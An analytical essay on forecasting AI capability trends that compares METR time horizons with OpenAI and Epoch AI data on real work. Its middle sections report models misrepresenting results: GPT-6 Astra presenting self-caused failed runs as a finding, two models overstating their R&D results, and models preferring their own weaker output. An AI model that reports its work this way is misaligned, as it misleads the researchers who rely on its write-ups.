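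Naam inferred METR-style horizons from Epoch AI's general index, which does overstate some models' ability at software, but not by enough to matter much. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 in general and 164 on software engineering. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the index rose 16 points while the horizon grew from about three and a half hours to a working week, or roughly one doubling per 4.6 points. A two-point correction would therefore shorten the inferred horizon by about a quarter and reduce a ratio of 33 to about 24.

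Impossible tasks could make a much bigger difference. If a tenth of the tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve with GPT-5's slope, that divides the 80% horizon by 2.4. If 15% are impossible, it is divided by 5.5, and if more than 20% are, there is no 80% horizon. The 50% horizon falls by only about a quarter when a tenth of the tasks are impossible. Nobody outside the companies knows the true share of impossible tasks, so 50% horizons make a fairer comparison.

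OpenAI's figures, an 80% horizon of 12 minutes and a 46% success rate at around three hours, roughly imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. METR's corresponding figure for GPT-6 Astra and its peers is a working week, almost 20 times as long. The gap is smaller than at 80% but still more than four doublings.

METR and OpenAI measure task length differently, which may explain most of the remaining gap. METR uses the time a newcomer takes, and on METR's own code newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as its staff. OpenAI uses the time its researchers would take, and they already know its systems. A task that takes a researcher two hours could easily take a newcomer 10 to 36 hours. At the upper end of that range, the gap at 50% nearly disappears.

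Naam's title, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is therefore too strong as a verdict on METR's measurements, but he is right about how people use them. A manager who reads "a working week" will think of a week of an experienced employee's time, while the comparable figure in OpenAI's data is a couple of hours.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. The rise from 23% to 46% since March suggests otherwise. A constant share of impossible tasks can't explain this conflict, because it would shorten the horizon by the same factor at both dates and leave the growth rate unchanged. The researchers may have begun delegating vaguer tasks over the summer, or four months may be too short for a reliable trend. Naam is surely right that more data would help, and he criticises Anthropic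 for releasing less than OpenAI and for making METR redact the strongest evidence in its report.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI avoided the delegation problem by choosing the tasks itself. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested six leading models on work the organisation does regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average.

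A score of 65% does not mean that AI can do 65% of the work. Epoch AI would hand over a task only if a model scored 100%, and someone would have rejected or revised any of these results if a person had submitted it. Models may also be meeting the easier criteria. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments.

In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to test other models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Each step might have passed an automatic check, but GPT-6 Astra misinterpreted the results, and a researcher who trusted its write-up would have drawn a false conclusion. In general, the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work.

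Three weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on newer models. None of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, the same as its predecessor in October, while Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. If the tasks and marking were the same in both rounds, one company's score rose 17 points with its new release and the other's didn't change. Yet the two models are almost level on Epoch AI's capability index, so the index would have been a poor guide to which was more useful at Epoch AI.

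Hong also found that on research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This preference could slow progress on judgment tasks in general. Developers who lack an automatic check often use a model as the judge, and if that model prefers bad work, training on its verdicts will teach other models to produce bad work.

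A forecaster can't yet fit a trend to these tests because there have been only two rounds, and tasks are dropped once AI masters them. Hong, Burnham and Bye removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Dropping solved tasks keeps the test useful, but the average score can then stay level while AI takes over more of the work. Counting the tasks that Epoch AI has handed over to AI would give a clearer record.

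Epoch AI's other study that autumn, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), tested whether AI could invent a training method. Epoch AI gave two models a problem that a recent human method had solved. Neither model had seen the method. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

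Ease of checking doesn't fully explain why models do better on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun than at inventing training methods, since both have clear measures of success. One difference is that the speedrun competition is public, so models can draw on years of published tricks. Tasks also differ in how quickly and cheaply an attempt can be checked. A proof checker can reject a bad step in seconds, but testing a new training method means training a model, so a researcher has to choose which few ideas to try. Extrapolation from verifiable tasks is therefore riskier when each attempt is slow or expensive.

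### Physical tasks

There is hardly any trend to extrapolate for physical work. METR's January note gives one figure, a time horizon of about two minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at making coffee in the real world. Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, had a time horizon of 320 minutes on software tasks, about 160 times as long.

There is little reason to assume that physical horizons grow as fast as software horizons. If they did, a gap that size would close in two and a half to three years. But one figure for one household job gives no growth rate, and a robot that can make coffee may be unable to fold a shirt. Feedback is also slower for physical tasks. One robot would need almost four years to make a million two-minute attempts, even if it never stopped and someone reset the kitchen instantly after each one. Developers can run attempts in simulation instead, but this only helps if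 the simulated kitchen behaves enough like a real one.

A forecaster can reasonably expect slower progress in physical work than in software over the next year. A three-year forecast should also allow for the possibility of a new training method, because such methods have produced the largest surprises in other areas.

### Adoption and economic effects

A forecast of what AI can do doesn't predict how much people will use it or gain from it. Hong, Burnham and Bye describe a "productivity paradox", in which AI keeps saturating new benchmarks while its economic impact seems to grow more slowly. They give three reasons why benchmarks mislead. Designers often calibrate them against earlier AI models instead of people, designers often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to score well on them.

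A steady rise in quality can also produce an uneven rise in value. Suppose an analyst takes ten hours to write a report. An AI draft takes three hours to check and eight to repair, so using it adds an hour. The next model's draft still takes three hours to check but only five to repair, which saves two hours. A later model's draft needs only a brief look before it is sent out, which saves nearly ten. The quality of the drafts may have risen by the same amount each time, but the time saved rose by three hours with the second model and by nearly eight with the last.

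The work that AI can't do limits the overall gain. If a person still has to do half of a job, the job gets done at most twice as fast, even if AI does the other half instantly. Cost matters too. According to Udinmwen, some AI researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. A leading AI company may consider that a good investment, but few other employers could. Employers also have to settle who is responsible for mistakes, and in some fields the law requires a qualified person to make the decisions.

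The AI Digest forecasters were close on several benchmarks for 2025, but they underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. Better capability forecasts would not have fixed either error. A forecaster can predict revenue by extrapolating from past revenue, then adjusting for capability and other factors.

### Confidence over one and three years

Even the most regular trend supports much less confidence over three years than over one. Suppose one forecaster uses METR's 196-day doubling time and another uses its latest figure of 3.6 months. Their forecasts differ by a factor of about three after one year and more than 20 after three, before allowing for any change in how developers train models. The growth rate is still the most reliable part of the forecast, because ErnestScribbler found that errors in the human timings affect it much less than they affect the horizons themselves.

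The ratings below are judgments about how far to trust an extension of the recent trend. "High" means growth should stay within the range of rates seen in recent years, and "low" means extending the trend is little better than an informed guess.

| Trend | Length of record | Quality of feedback | Confidence over one year | Confidence over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of well-specified software tasks | Since 2019, with most models since 2023 | Fast and automatic | High | Moderate for direction, low for exact length |
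| Mathematics problems with checkable answers or proofs | Since 2021 | Fast and automatic | High | Moderate, because the tests fill up |
| Broad capability index | Since 2022 | Mostly automatic, over many tests | High | Moderate |
| Operating a computer | Since April 2024, with a change of benchmark | Automatic, but slower to run | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Research tasks delegated at OpenAI | March to November 2026 | Real work, but the mix of tasks changes | Moderate for direction, low for exact rate | Low |
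| Inventing new training methods | One study, October 2026 | Clear score, but each trial is slow and expensive | Low | Low |
| Designing evaluations and similar judgment tasks | About one year | Slow expert grading on a coarse scale | Low | Very low |
| Household physical tasks | One measurement | Slow, and hard to repeat in large numbers | Low | Very low |
| Adoption and economic effects, predicted from capability alone | Several years of revenue data, but no stable link to capability | Delayed, with many other causes | Low | Very low |
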